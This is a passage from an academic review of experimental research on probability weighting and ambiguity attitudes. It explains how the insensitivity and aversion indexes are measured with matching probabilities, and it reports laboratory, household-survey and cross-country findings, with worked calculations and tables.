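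The Allais effect has held up less well than the fourfold pattern. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, 82% of respondents preferred a sure 2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When they removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% preferred the remaining 33% chance of 2,500 to the remaining 34% chance of 2,400. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, gathered 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the effect is fragile. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle outcome is close to the best one, and when the experimenter presents each option as a simple list of outcomes and probabilities. With some other designs, people tend to switch in the opposite direction.

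This is a problem for anyone who treats the Allais choices as the main evidence for nonlinear weights, but it is weaker evidence against the inverse-S curve than it may seem. Even with that curve, the effect appears only when the best outcome is worth just a little more than the middle one, as with Kahneman and Tversky's amounts of 2,500 and 2,400. Experiments with amounts farther apart should often show no effect even if every participant has an inverse-S curve. The dependence on hypothetical payoffs is harder to dismiss, because Tversky and Kahneman had maintained that the major violations of expected utility appear with and without real incentives.

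### Probabilities below one per cent

The experiments described here measured weights for probabilities between 1% and 99%, and several stopped at 5% or 10%. Researchers have recorded a few choices involving smaller probabilities but have measured hardly any weights for them. Kahneman and Tversky found in 1979 that 72% of respondents preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 to a sure 5, which has the same average value, and that 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. If the value function has an exponent of 0.88, the choice about gains implies that w(0.001) exceeds 0.0023, more than twice the probability. It sets no upper limit on the weight, and it doesn't show why the other 28% chose the sure 5. Some of them may have treated the chance as zero.

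In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) tried to correct survey answers about risky life choices for probability weighting. They note that nobody has measured weights below 1%, and that extending Gonzalez and Wu's curve gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of about 0.002. Tversky and Kahneman's curve gives it about 0.0002. The two formulas differ by a factor of less than two at 1%, but by a factor of eight at one in a million. The laboratory data don't favour either figure, so predictions about disasters or lottery jackpots that rest on these curves depend mostly on which formula the modeller chose.

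## Laboratory bets on events with unknown probabilities

Suppose a woman would rather win $100 if the price of copper rises tomorrow than win $100 if a coin lands heads. She may like unknown probabilities, or she may think copper is more likely than not to rise. Experimenters already had to separate decision weights from utility when probabilities were stated. With ambiguous events they also have to account for beliefs, because nobody has given the woman a probability for copper.

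Ellsberg's urns avoid part of the problem, because the symmetry between the colours fixes the believed probability of each at one half. Utility and the weighting of known probabilities still affect choices, but a single kind of question removes both effects.

### Matching probabilities

*Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker, 2016) describes a procedure in which a person chooses between two boxes, K and U, that each hold 100 purple and yellow balls. She can see the mix only in box K. She wins €15 if a purple ball is drawn from the box she chooses, and she may switch the winning colour. If she prefers box K when it has 50 purple balls, the computer next offers it with 25, and it keeps adjusting the number until she is indifferent or has answered six times. If she is indifferent when box K has 40 purple balls, her matching probability for drawing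 purple from box U is 0.40, which means she finds a known 40% chance as good as the bet on box U.

To see what this number measures, let P(E) be the probability that an event E would have for her if she did not mind ambiguity. She converts it into a weight with a function w_S that belongs to the kind of event in question, and she converts known probabilities into weights with the ordinary function w. Both bets pay x or, failing that, y. If q is the matching probability, the two bets are equally good, and so

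w_S(P(E)) · [U(x) − U(y)] = w(q) · [U(x) − U(y)]

w_S(P(E)) = w(q)

q = w⁻¹(w_S(P(E)))

Utility cancels in the second line because both bets offer the same two prizes. In the third line, applying w⁻¹ removes the weighting of known probabilities and leaves m(p) = w⁻¹(w_S(p)), which reflects only the effect of ambiguity. If a person treats known and unknown probabilities alike, then w_S = w and her matching probability equals P(E), whatever the shape of w.

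For example, someone with Tversky and Kahneman's median curve for gains might match purple from box U to a known 40% chance. Purple then gets a weight of 0.37 in that bet, while a known 50% chance gets 0.42. The experimenter measures her attitude to ambiguity by comparing 0.40 with 0.50 rather than by using the weights, which also include her ordinary distortion of probabilities. The comparison also saves a great deal of work because it doesn't require her utility for €15. Abdellaoui and colleagues had earlier measured attitudes to ambiguity by estimating beliefs, utilities and weights separately for each person.

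The proof assumes that the rank-dependent formula holds and that the prize has the same utility whichever box it comes from. The second assumption seems safe for €15 in cash.

### The indexes a and b

One matching probability can't distinguish a dislike of ambiguity from insensitivity to likelihood, so Dimmock and colleagues also use boxes with ten colours. A bet on one colour from the unknown box has a probability of 0.1 by symmetry, and a bet on any of nine colours has 0.9. They then fit the straight line c + s·p to the three matching probabilities and calculate the same two indexes as for a neo-additive weighting function:

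- a = 1 − s, the index of a-insensitivity
- b = 1 − s − 2c, the index of ambiguity aversion

Suppose a person's matching probabilities are 0.18, 0.45 and 0.66 for events of probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of 0.13, so a = 0.4 and b = 0.14. She is somewhat averse to ambiguity overall, but she would rather bet on one colour out of ten from the unknown box than take a known 10% chance. The calculation assumes she feels the same about the unknown two-colour box and the unknown ten-colour box.

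The index a measures only the insensitivity that ambiguity adds. Under neo-additive weighting the slopes multiply, so if this person's weighting function for known probabilities has a slope of 0.8, ten extra percentage points of likelihood add 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 = 4.8 points of weight to an ambiguous event. Someone with a = 0 can still be quite insensitive to the likelihood of ambiguous events, because she may be just as insensitive to known probabilities.

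The method works for any outcomes that a person can rank. In *Belief hedges*, by Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021), the prize may be a state of health, in which case the worst outcome is usually death. This makes the method convenient for medicine, where success rates are often uncertain and utilities are hard to measure. A patient with a = 0.43 and b = 0.08, the values in one of the paper's examples, has the line 0.175 + 0.57p. A treatment that raises an uncertain chance of recovery from 60% to 70% is worth 5.7 points of known probability to her, and one that raises it from 90% to certainty is worth 31. She undervalues partial improvements by a factor of nearly two and greatly overvalues the last step. The patient is imaginary and the experiments described in this section paid in money, so these figures are implied by the indexes, not measured.

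### Events with no symmetry

Outside the urns there is usually nothing like symmetry to fix a belief, and copper is a case in point. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, found a way to cancel the beliefs without learning what they are. They divide the possibilities into three events that exclude one another, for example a stock index falling by more than 0.2%, staying within 0.2% of its starting value, or rising by more than 0.2%. They measure a matching probability for each event and for each event's complement (the other two events taken together). Then

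a = 1 − (sum for the three complements) + (sum for the three single events)

b = 1 − (sum of all six) / 3

If a person is neutral towards ambiguity, her matching probabilities equal her beliefs, so those for the three single events add up to 1. Each event belongs to exactly two complements, so the matching probabilities for the complements add up to 2. Both indexes are therefore zero, whether she thinks the three events are equally likely or one is four times as likely as another.

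If her matching probabilities instead lie on a line, c + s·P(E), the sum for the single events is 3c + s and the sum for the complements is 3c + 2s, so neither sum depends on her beliefs. The first formula gives 1 − s and the second gives 1 − s − 2c, the same indexes as before. *Belief hedges* compares this to a hedge in finance, where someone combines several gambles so that their uncertainties cancel. The method also works with more than three events, provided that the bets together cover every possibility evenly.

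The cancellation is exact for every set of beliefs only if the matching probabilities lie on a line. Suppose that they follow a curve, m(p) = p^0.6 / (p^0.6 + (1 − p)^0.6), which is Gonzalez and Wu's formula with γ = 0.6 and δ = 1. The same person then gets a different a for different beliefs:

| Beliefs about the three events | Index a |
|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.39 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.29 |
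| 2%, 8%, 90% | 0.13 |

Her attitude is the same across the rows. The curve is steep near 0 and 1, so she looks more sensitive when she is nearly sure what will happen. For reasons like this, Baillon and colleagues recommend avoiding events that people consider less than 5% or more than 95% likely. An experimenter who doesn't know people's beliefs can't always tell whether the events meet this condition.

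### Likely and unlikely events, gains and losses

Many experiments have found that people seek ambiguity when the chance of winning is small, as Ellsberg predicted in 1962, although theorists mostly assumed that people always dislike it. With gains, people tend to prefer a known chance when the ambiguous event is likely, care less at moderate likelihoods, and prefer the ambiguous bet when the event is unlikely. Dimmock and colleagues found the same pattern in a survey of the Dutch population.

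Insensitivity can produce a preference for ambiguous bets on unlikely events. A person who treats all uncertain events as closer to fifty-fifty than they are overestimates the chance of a 10% event and underestimates that of a 90% one. A general dislike of ambiguity could not produce this preference, because it would lower the matching probability of every event.

With losses, the matching probability is the known chance of losing an amount that is exactly as bad as losing it if the ambiguous event happens. A high matching probability now means aversion, since the person finds the ambiguous event as threatening as a larger known risk. Insensitivity therefore predicts the opposite preferences:

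| | Unlikely event | Likely event |
|---|---|---|
| Event brings a gain | prefers ambiguity | avoids ambiguity |
| Event brings a loss | avoids ambiguity | prefers ambiguity |

The experiments broadly agree with the table, which has the same form as the fourfold pattern for stated probabilities. *Belief hedges* notes that, for losses overall, people seek ambiguity more often than they avoid it. A person's b for gains is therefore a poor guide to her attitude toward an uncertain loss.

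### Familiar and unfamiliar sources

In 1995 Amos Tversky and Craig Fox studied bets on football games, the weather and stock prices. They found that an event has more impact when it makes an impossible outcome possible, or a possible outcome certain, than when it makes a possible outcome more likely. This was true whether or not the probabilities were stated, but people were less sensitive to changes in likelihood when the probabilities were unknown. Tversky and Fox called a group of events that arise from the same mechanism a source of uncertainty. A person can have different attitudes to different sources, such as the temperature in one city and the result of a football game.

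Abdellaoui and colleagues used the idea in experiments with urns and natural events. Their separate weighting functions for different sources are the w_S in the proof above. They and others found that insensitivity tends to be stronger for less familiar sources.

A person's attitude to ambiguity can differ between sets of events drawn from the same urn, so an index measured on one set may not carry over to another. *Belief hedges* uses Ellsberg's urn with 90 numbered balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. If the three events are red, non-red with an odd number and non-red with an even number, all the probabilities are known and both indexes should be zero. If the events are red, black and yellow, a person who dislikes ambiguity will show it.

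If unfamiliarity increases insensitivity, information should reduce it. *Learning under ambiguity* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 64 finance students in Rotterdam. The experiment used 328 companies that had recently listed on the New York Stock Exchange, because a new stock has no price history. Each student drew four stocks at random without learning their names. The students then received options that paid, for example, €20 if the stock rose by more than 0.5% on its 21st trading day, and said at which of 20 prices they would sell. They saw no past returns for two stocks, the first week's returns for one and the first month's for another. The experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision.

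The median index of insensitivity fell from 0.32 with no information to 0.19 after a month of returns. One week of returns made no detectable difference. Pessimism did not change after a month of returns, and the students were if anything slightly optimistic. Their pessimism was more stable across conditions than their insensitivity, which suggests that pessimism is more of a personal trait.

These figures come from selling prices, not matching probabilities, so 0.32 includes the students' insensitivity to known probabilities as well as the insensitivity that ambiguity added. The drop is easier to interpret than the level, because each student presumably treated known probabilities the same way throughout. Shifting beliefs don't explain the drop either, because the students' average probability for each of the three events stayed between 27% and 39% in every condition, far from the near-certainty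 that makes people look more sensitive. The small sample weakens the evidence. Only 46 students remained in the one-month condition after the exclusion of those whose answers violated the model, and the comparison with no information had a p-value of 0.04.

### Time pressure

Insensitivity may come from a poor grasp of the likelihoods, in which case anything that makes it harder to think should increase it. Baillon, Huang and colleagues tested this with 104 students, who bet €20 on changes in the Amsterdam stock index during the roughly 25-minute experiment. For each event, students chose between betting on it and a series of bets with known chances. One group had 25 seconds per question in the first part and no time limit in the second, and a control group had no time limit in either.

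In the control group, a was between 0.15 and 0.17. It was 0.34 for students under time pressure and returned to the control group's level when they had unlimited time. Time pressure had no effect on b.

The result fits the idea that a reflects understanding while b reflects taste, but some of the increase in a may be ordinary error. The students under pressure also gave more inconsistent answers, and sometimes valued an event more highly than a larger event that contained it. A student who answers at random gives single events and their complements about the same matching probability on average, which makes a equal to 1. The increase is also relative to known probabilities, because matching probabilities compare unknown probabilities with known ones. Hurrying could therefore make people more averse to uncertainty in general without changing b, as long as it affects known and unknown probabilities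 equally.

### Doubt about the right probability

Henkel (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, tested a more specific cause of insensitivity. Under the ambiguity interpretation of the neo-additive line, a person considers a range of probabilities around her best estimate, and the wider the range, the less her choices respond to that estimate. If so, people who report more doubt about the probability should be more insensitive, and increasing their doubt should make them more so.

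The 126 participants, almost all of them students, bet €10 on whether the average temperature would rise, fall or stay about the same from one day to the next. The days were either four days or eight weeks ahead. Henkel measured a and b with the three-event method. Separately, the participants gave their best guess of each event's probability and used a slider to show how precise they thought it was, which produced a range such as 30% to 50%. The bets on weather and the known lotteries paid out at the same time, so that impatience could not favour either one. After removing people with erratic answers, Henkel analysed 113 participants and got these averages for two ways of dividing up the temperature changes:

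| | Four days ahead | Eight weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the probability range | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Index a | 0.46 and 0.51 | 0.66 and 0.67 |
| Index b | −0.13 and −0.13 | −0.14 and −0.11 |

Participants with wider ranges also tended to have higher values of a (correlation 0.50). Range width had no relation to ambiguity aversion (−0.02). Henkel divided the participants into four groups by how much their ranges widened from four days to eight weeks. On average, a rose by 0.43 in the group with the largest increase and fell by 0.10 in the group with the smallest.

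This is good evidence that doubt matters, but doubt doesn't explain everything. In Henkel's regression, a is still about 0.32 for a person who reports no doubt, although errors in measuring doubt would push that figure up. The reported width accounts for 24% of the variation in a, and stable differences between people account for a further 39%.

The causal claim also calls for caution, for two reasons. Participants received no reward for reporting their ranges accurately, so people who favor the middle of any scale may have given both wide ranges and flat matching probabilities. That could not explain why the ranges widened and the matching probabilities flattened as the date moved further away. More seriously, the distance of the date also changes beliefs. Four days ahead, a participant who knows the forecast may be fairly sure that it will get warmer, while eight weeks ahead the three events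 may seem about equally likely. With a curved matching function, this change in beliefs alone raises a, as the table of beliefs showed, so it may have contributed to the increase.

The negative values of b mean that Henkel's participants preferred, on average, betting on the weather to betting on known chances. The students who bet on the Amsterdam index also slightly preferred it to known chances. But with Ellsberg's urns, most people prefer the known chance at even odds. This may be because they suspect the experimenter of filling the unknown urn against them, whereas nobody in the laboratory controls the weather or the stock market. If so, some of the aversion to ambiguity comes from distrust of how the urn was filled.

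### Very unlikely events

None of this is very informative about rare events, because the three-event method works badly for them. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*, used a different method that does not require fitting a line or making assumptions about beliefs. If a person is neutral towards ambiguity, the matching probabilities of two mutually exclusive events must add up to the matching probability of either one happening. If she overweights rare events, each counts for more alone than as part of a larger event, so the two matching probabilities add up to more than the matching probability of the larger event.

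Ninety-nine students each saw a bag of tickets marked with numbers between 1 and 200, but did not know how many tickets it held or which numbers were on them. Each student picked six numbers. The events were that a ticket drawn from the bag had one particular number of the six, either of two, and so on up to any of the six. Someone who thinks that all numbers are equally likely gives these events probabilities from 0.5% to 3%. Half of the students could win €300. The others received €300 at the start and could lose it. There was only a 6% chance that any of a student's choices would count, so the stakes were smaller than they sound.

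The separate matching probabilities exceeded the combined one by a median of 0.15 to 0.45 percentage points for gains, depending on the events, and by 0.75 to 0.95 points for losses. These differences are large relative to the probability of about 0.5% that a single number should have. The students also underweighted near-certain events. The matching probabilities of an event and its complement nearly always added up to 100%, so there was little general aversion to ambiguity. In a follow-up, 61 students answered one choice at a time instead of filling in a list. The effect for unlikely gains was weaker, at 0.05 points, but the effect for nearly certain gains remained.

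Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu then used a statistical method to sort the students into three groups. On the measure for unlikely events, 52% were close to neutral, 39% overweighted such events mildly and 9% strongly, and no group neglected them. About a third of the students were close to neutral for both unlikely and nearly certain events.

The strongest overweighters had an average excess of about 5.4 points, and the list of known probabilities stopped at 5.5%. A student who takes the ambiguous bet on every line for every event gets an excess of 5.5 + 5.5 − 5.5 = 5.5 points. Most of this group probably did that, which would mean that they treated a 0.5% event and a 3% event alike, and that their true matching probabilities may have been higher than the list allowed.

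For everyone else, the experiment provides a check on the neo-additive line, on which the excess equals the intercept c for any two events. The averages imply a c of about 11 percentage points for the Amsterdam stock index and about 30 for Henkel's four-day bets, but the median student's excess was less than one point. The comparison is loose, because the prizes and events differed and the list's finer steps around the neutral answer may have drawn people towards it. But the gap is so large that the line must greatly exaggerate the pull of very rare events for most people. The curve probably rises steeply near zero instead of jumping. These are matching probabilities, so they show what ambiguity adds to the weight of a rare event and not the weight itself, which also depends on the unmeasured part of the ordinary curve.

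Overweighting of this kind could make people vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together cost money for nothing. Suppose a homeowner treats each of two rare disasters as equivalent to a known 1.5% risk, and the chance that either one will happen as equivalent to a known 2% risk. Either disaster would cost her €300, and for simplicity, assume that she values known risks at their average cost. She will pay up to €4.50 to insure against each disaster separately, but only up to €6 for a policy that covers both. An insurer who sells the policies separately can collect up to €9 for cover that she values at €6.

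Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu adapted the argument from a similar one that Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler had made about loss aversion. They did not test it on their students. The argument works only if the homeowner considers each policy alone, because she may well notice that she is paying too much if she sees the two side by side. Someone must also describe the disasters to her, because people can't overweight an event they have never thought of.

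## Surveys of the general population

Nearly all the participants in the experiments on ambiguous events were students, who are younger than most people and more practised with numbers. They may therefore treat uncertainty differently from the general population. To check, economists have put short versions of the same bets into household surveys.

### Coloured balls in Dutch and American homes

Dimmock and colleagues ran their bets on boxes of coloured balls in a Dutch internet panel, which recruits households to mirror the population and gives a computer to those without one. The questions took about five minutes. The main analysis covers 666 adults, and for each of them a random draw picked one choice to play for €15. They gave these matching probabilities:

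| Probability for someone neutral to ambiguity | Mean matching probability | Median matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

The index a is one minus the slope of the best-fitting line. The middle of three evenly spaced points does not affect the slope, so the slope for the mean answers is (0.69 − 0.22)/0.8 = 0.5875, and a = 0.41. The line passes through the average of the three answers, 0.437, at a probability of 0.5, so its intercept c is 0.437 − 0.5 × 0.5875 = 0.143, and b = 1 − 0.5875 − 2 × 0.143 = 0.127. The published b is 0.12, a difference that rounding in the three means could explain. On average, Dutch respondents treated ten extra points of likelihood as equivalent to about six points of known probability.

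The medians are much closer to neutral. A line through them gives an a of 0.01 and a b of 0.08. The median of people's own a indexes is 0.29, because the person in the middle on one question is usually not in the middle on the next. A minority with very flat or erratic answers pulls the mean index up. One person had an index of 2.21, which is possible only for someone who gives a likelier event a lower matching probability than a less likely one.

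People's first choice on each question shows the same pattern and takes less calculation to interpret. When one colour in ten would win, 49% preferred the unknown box and 34% the known one. At even odds, 68% preferred the known box, and when nine colours in ten would win, 53% did.

Many people contradicted themselves. After finding each person's matching probability, the computer offered them a choice between the unknown box and a known chance. When the known chance was clearly better than their matching probability, 20% chose the unknown box, and when it was clearly worse, 34% chose the known chance. Some of these people may have been nearly indifferent between the two options, since a programming error gave about a third of people a check question too similar to their original choice.

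Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Ambiguity Attitudes and Economic Behavior*, put the same three kinds of question to more than 3,000 members of a representative American panel, with prizes of $15. Americans were less averse to ambiguity than the Dutch. At even odds, 51% of Americans preferred the known box, 37% the unknown one and 12% neither. But about as many were insensitive, 78% compared with 75% in the Netherlands. These two shares include everyone whose index is above zero, however slightly, so they give little indication of how strong the insensitivity is. The median American found a bet on one colour in ten as good as a known 15% chance. For nine colours in ten, the average matching probability was 82%.

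### When the prize is imaginary

Half of the Dutch sample answered the same questions with no money at stake. Their average b was 0.07, against 0.12 in the paid half, and almost all the difference came from people with little education. In the unpaid half, people who trusted others less seemed more averse to ambiguity, and the indexes were seldom related to people's financial decisions. Dimmock and colleagues therefore left the unpaid half out of their main results.

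Two earlier surveys of similar samples had found no difference between real and hypothetical prizes when the probabilities were known. Dimmock and colleagues suggest that the ambiguous bets are more complex, and that hypothetical questions work best with sophisticated people and simple tasks. A laboratory test on students could easily have missed the problem, because the people who caused it rarely take part in such tests.

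### Bets on the stock market

Coloured balls make beliefs easy to control, but people's savings do not depend on them. In *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025) offered members of the same Dutch panel bets on the Amsterdam stock index. They invited the person who handles each household's finances and ran six rounds between November 2018 and May 2021. The final sample had 2,177 people and more than 11,000 sets of answers.

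The events concerned the value of €1,000 in the index after six months. For each event, people made three or four choices between winning €20 if it happened and winning €20 with a known chance on a wheel of fortune. The average matching probabilities were:

| Value after six months | Event | Its complement | How often the event happened, 1999–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than €1,100 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
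| less than €950 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| €950 to €1,100 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Sum | 1.28 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

For someone neutral to ambiguity, the sums would be 1 and 2. The three-event formula gives a = 1 − 1.50 + 1.28 = 0.78 and b = 1 − 2.78/3 = 0.07. So these people were barely averse to ambiguity on average, but they treated ten extra points of likelihood as only about two points of known probability.

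Part of this comes from mistakes. Each round included eight pairs of events in which one event contained the other. For instance, an index investment worth more than €1,100 is also worth more than €1,000. In 14% of these comparisons, people gave the narrower event the higher matching probability, which no sensible theory of choice allows. In any one round, 55% of people did so at least once. If each comparison had independently gone wrong 14% of the time, about 70% of people would have made at least one mistake (1 − 0.86⁸). The mistakes therefore seem to be concentrated among certain people, although this calculation is rough because the pairs overlap.

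Mistakes were more common when people thought the two events had happened about equally often, so most were not random clicking. For example, "at most €1,100" contains both "less than €950" and "€950 to €1,100". People judged "less than €950" to be much rarer than "at most €1,100" and got that comparison wrong 10% of the time. They judged "€950 to €1,100" to be closer in frequency to "at most €1,100" and got that comparison wrong 24% of the time.

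### Why the fitted figure is lower

Von Gaudecker and colleagues fitted a model in which each matching probability is a point on a neo-additive line plus a random error, rather than rely on the raw index. For each person and round, they estimated the line, the person's beliefs and the typical size of the error, requiring the line's slope to lie between 0 and 1 and the beliefs to be proper probabilities. Mean insensitivity under this model is 0.58, well below 0.78.

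Random error alone can't explain the gap. The raw index only adds and subtracts matching probabilities, so errors that average zero would cancel out over thousands of answers. But careless, random clicking pushes the raw index towards 1, as it may have done for the students under time pressure. The model can attribute much of that increase to error.

The limits a model places on the slope also affect the average. The raw index was above 1 for a quarter of the sample. If three people have raw indexes of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4, their average is 0.8, but a model that caps the index at 1 lowers it to 0.67.

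Requiring beliefs to lie between 0 and 1 can work in the same direction. If the slope is 0.22, the matching probabilities of two uncertain events can differ by at most 0.22. When a person's answers differ by more than that, the raw calculation can still fit them by implying a belief below 0 or above 1, which happened in four out of ten sets of answers. The model must instead fit a steeper line, meaning less insensitivity, or a larger error.

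There are good reasons to prefer the fitted figure. The two methods agree almost perfectly for people who answer consistently and don't overreact to likelihood, so the gap comes from everyone else. The model also better predicted choices that von Gaudecker and colleagues had left out of the estimation, especially for people with a high raw index. The raw index is higher for people who make larger errors (a correlation of 0.3), while the fitted figure isn't correlated with error size.

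But the ceiling at 1 can also bias the estimate downward. If a person's true insensitivity is 0.9 and the raw index is 0.6 in one round and 1.2 in the next, the raw average is right, but the ceiling lowers it to 0.8. The fitted figure is therefore probably somewhat too low for very insensitive people, just as the raw one is too high for careless people. The difference between 0.58 and 0.78 is best read as the uncertainty about how insensitive the average Dutch household is to the likelihood of stock market events. Both figures are higher than the 0.41 from the boxes of balls.

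### Four types of people

To describe the differences between people, von Gaudecker and colleagues estimated one set of parameters per person for all six rounds, which brought the mean insensitivity down to 0.52. They then had an algorithm sort people into four groups with similar parameters. In the table, the last column supposes that someone thinks a stock market event has a 25, 50 or 75% chance, and gives the percentage of the time that they would bet on the event instead of a wheel with the same chance. (The paper measures ambiguity aversion on a scale half as long as b, so the table doubles its figures.)

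| Type | Share of people | Insensitivity | Ambiguity aversion (b) | Typical error | Bets on the event at 25 / 50 / 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neutral | 30% | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 70 / 50 / 31 |
| Ambiguity averse | 27% | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 58 / 15 / 1 |
| Ambiguity seeking | 23% | 0.64 | −0.11 | 0.15 | 93 / 64 / 24 |
| High noise | 20% | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 60 / 45 / 30 |

Half of the population therefore combines strong insensitivity with fairly consistent answers, and the two groups in that half differ mainly in whether they like ambiguity. Even the near-neutral people are somewhat insensitive. The high-noise people's answers are weak evidence of their attitudes. These people gave the narrower of two events the higher matching probability in 25% of comparisons, about twice as often as the others.

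These groups are less distinct than the ones Bruhin and colleagues found for known probabilities, where nearly everyone clearly belonged to one type. Here the individual estimates spread over the whole range with no visible gaps, and the algorithm sets the boundaries between groups. One statistical criterion favoured three groups and another favoured fourteen. Von Gaudecker and colleagues chose four as a manageable summary. With three, most of the ambiguity-seeking people would have joined the near-neutral group.

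### Stability

If two people's insensitivity differed by 0.10 in one of the first three rounds, it differed by only about 0.036 on average in one of the last three. Ambiguity aversion was even less persistent, with the same initial difference shrinking to 0.025. Surveys of risk aversion give similar results, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.48 between measurements at least a month apart.

Such figures could mean that attitudes change or that one round measures them badly. To tell which, von Gaudecker and colleagues used only the part of an early measurement that another early round could predict, which removes errors specific to one round. After this correction, a difference of 0.10 between people in early insensitivity corresponded to one of 0.095 to 0.097 later, and ambiguity aversion and the size of the error were just as stable. The ranking of people hardly changed over two and a half years,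 which included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. All three measures rose slightly in May 2020 and then fell back.

The correction assumes that a person's errors in different rounds are unrelated. If someone misunderstands the questions in the same way every time, the correction will treat the misunderstanding as a stable attitude.

In November 2019 people also bet on whether the coming winter would be warmer than the previous five. Insensitivity was about 0.05 higher for the weather than for the stock market. After the same correction for error, a difference between two people in ambiguity aversion towards stocks was just as large for the weather, but a difference in insensitivity was only about 60% as large. This supports the idea from the laboratory that aversion is a matter of taste, while insensitivity depends partly on what a person knows about the events.

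A study of 295 investors in another Dutch panel found the same contrast. They bet on the Amsterdam stock index, a foreign index, Bitcoin and a company they knew. Correlations between assets were 0.62 to 0.74 for ambiguity aversion but only 0.35 to 0.55 for insensitivity. The investors were less insensitive about the familiar company. Owning investments did not make them sensitive in general. Von Gaudecker and colleagues note that their median raw insensitivity score for the Amsterdam index was 1, or 0.89 without the invalid answers.

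These investors also valued lotteries that gave them a known chance, from 17% to 83%, of winning €15. About 85% of them were insensitive to the known chances as well, if utility is assumed to equal money for such small sums. Investors who were more insensitive to known chances tended to show a larger increase in insensitivity when the chances were ambiguous.

### Students in thirty countries

Most of the evidence comes from rich Western countries, particularly the Netherlands. *Off the Charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018) compared 2,939 students in 30 countries, from Nicaragua and Ethiopia to Japan. The sample doesn't cover people outside universities, but it does show whether the pattern is limited to a few places.

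The students gave certainty equivalents for gambles on an urn with eight balls numbered 1 to 8, and for the same gambles on an urn where some numbers might be missing and others repeated. The ambiguity premium is the difference between the two certainty equivalents, as a share of the prize. For every ten-point increase in probability, the premium rose by about 1.7 percentage points for gains and about one point for losses. The students were therefore less sensitive to likelihood under ambiguity, since otherwise the premium would have been the same at every probability.

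The 0.17 is not directly comparable to the Dutch 0.41 because the two numbers measure different things. With neo-additive weights and utility equal to money, the slope of the premium equals a times the slope of the weighting function for known probabilities. If that second slope is 0.6, then 0.17 corresponds to an a of 0.28.

L'Haridon and colleagues found insensitivity in nearly all countries, for both gains and losses. Countries where students were more insensitive for gains also tended to be more insensitive for losses (correlation 0.74). Unlike the household surveys, this experiment found no clear preference for ambiguity at small chances of winning, possibly because the students valued all the known gambles before the unknown ones and so never compared the two urns directly. Ambiguity affects choices more when people see a known option alongside the ambiguous one.

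Insensitivity was greater in richer countries, which is surprising if insensitivity reflects poor education. Eleven national characteristics, such as income, inequality and distance from the equator, accounted for 85% of the differences between countries in the premium for gains and 45% for losses. With only 30 countries, that many characteristics would fit quite well by chance.

Individual differences were much harder to explain. Sex, age, grades, field of study and cultural attitudes together accounted for about 3% of the variation between students. The measurements were also very noisy. When two gambles differed only in whether the smaller outcome was €0 or €5, their premiums correlated at only 0.24 for a one-in-eight chance and 0.53 for a seven-in-eight chance.

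In L'Haridon and colleagues' comparison, the features of the gambles and students' individual reactions to them explained about three quarters of the remaining variation in valuations when probabilities were known, compared with 19% for ambiguity premiums over gains. The comparison makes responses to ambiguity look less predictable than they are. The premium is the difference between two valuations that both rise with probability, so subtraction removes most of the predictable part and keeps the errors of both.

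### Who is more insensitive

The surveys with coloured balls found few links between insensitivity and personal characteristics. In the Dutch survey, people who knew more about finance were slightly less insensitive, and all the characteristics together explained 5% of the variation in insensitivity. In the American survey, men and white respondents were somewhat more insensitive, and the characteristics explained less than 5%. Von Gaudecker and colleagues cite a later analysis of American data in which better educated people were more insensitive.

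With six rounds per person and a separate estimate of error, the links are clearer. The four Dutch types differ as follows:

| | Near neutral | Ambiguity averse | Ambiguity seeking | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a degree or other tertiary education | 56% | 33% | 38% | 28% |
| Numeracy (standard deviations from the average) | +0.63 | −0.20 | +0.05 | −0.72 |
| Average age | 54 | 55 | 57 | 65 |
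| Average financial assets, adjusted for household size | €55,000 | €23,000 | €39,000 | €34,000 |

The best educated, most numerate and wealthiest people are the least insensitive to probability. The model attributes the least numerate people's answers mostly to error, so they don't come out as the most insensitive, though many of them would look very insensitive under the raw index. A survey that measures insensitivity once and doesn't allow for error therefore can't easily distinguish people who treat different likelihoods as alike from people who find the questions hard.

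Expertise seems to help only on some subjects. In *Are physicians rational under ambiguity?*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024) recruited 127 American physicians and 130 other people online in April 2020. The participants bet $10 on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index and in the number of new Covid-19 cases. The average insensitivity, worked out from the estimates in the paper, was:

| | Dow Jones index | Covid-19 cases |
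|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Others | 1.05 | 0.86 |

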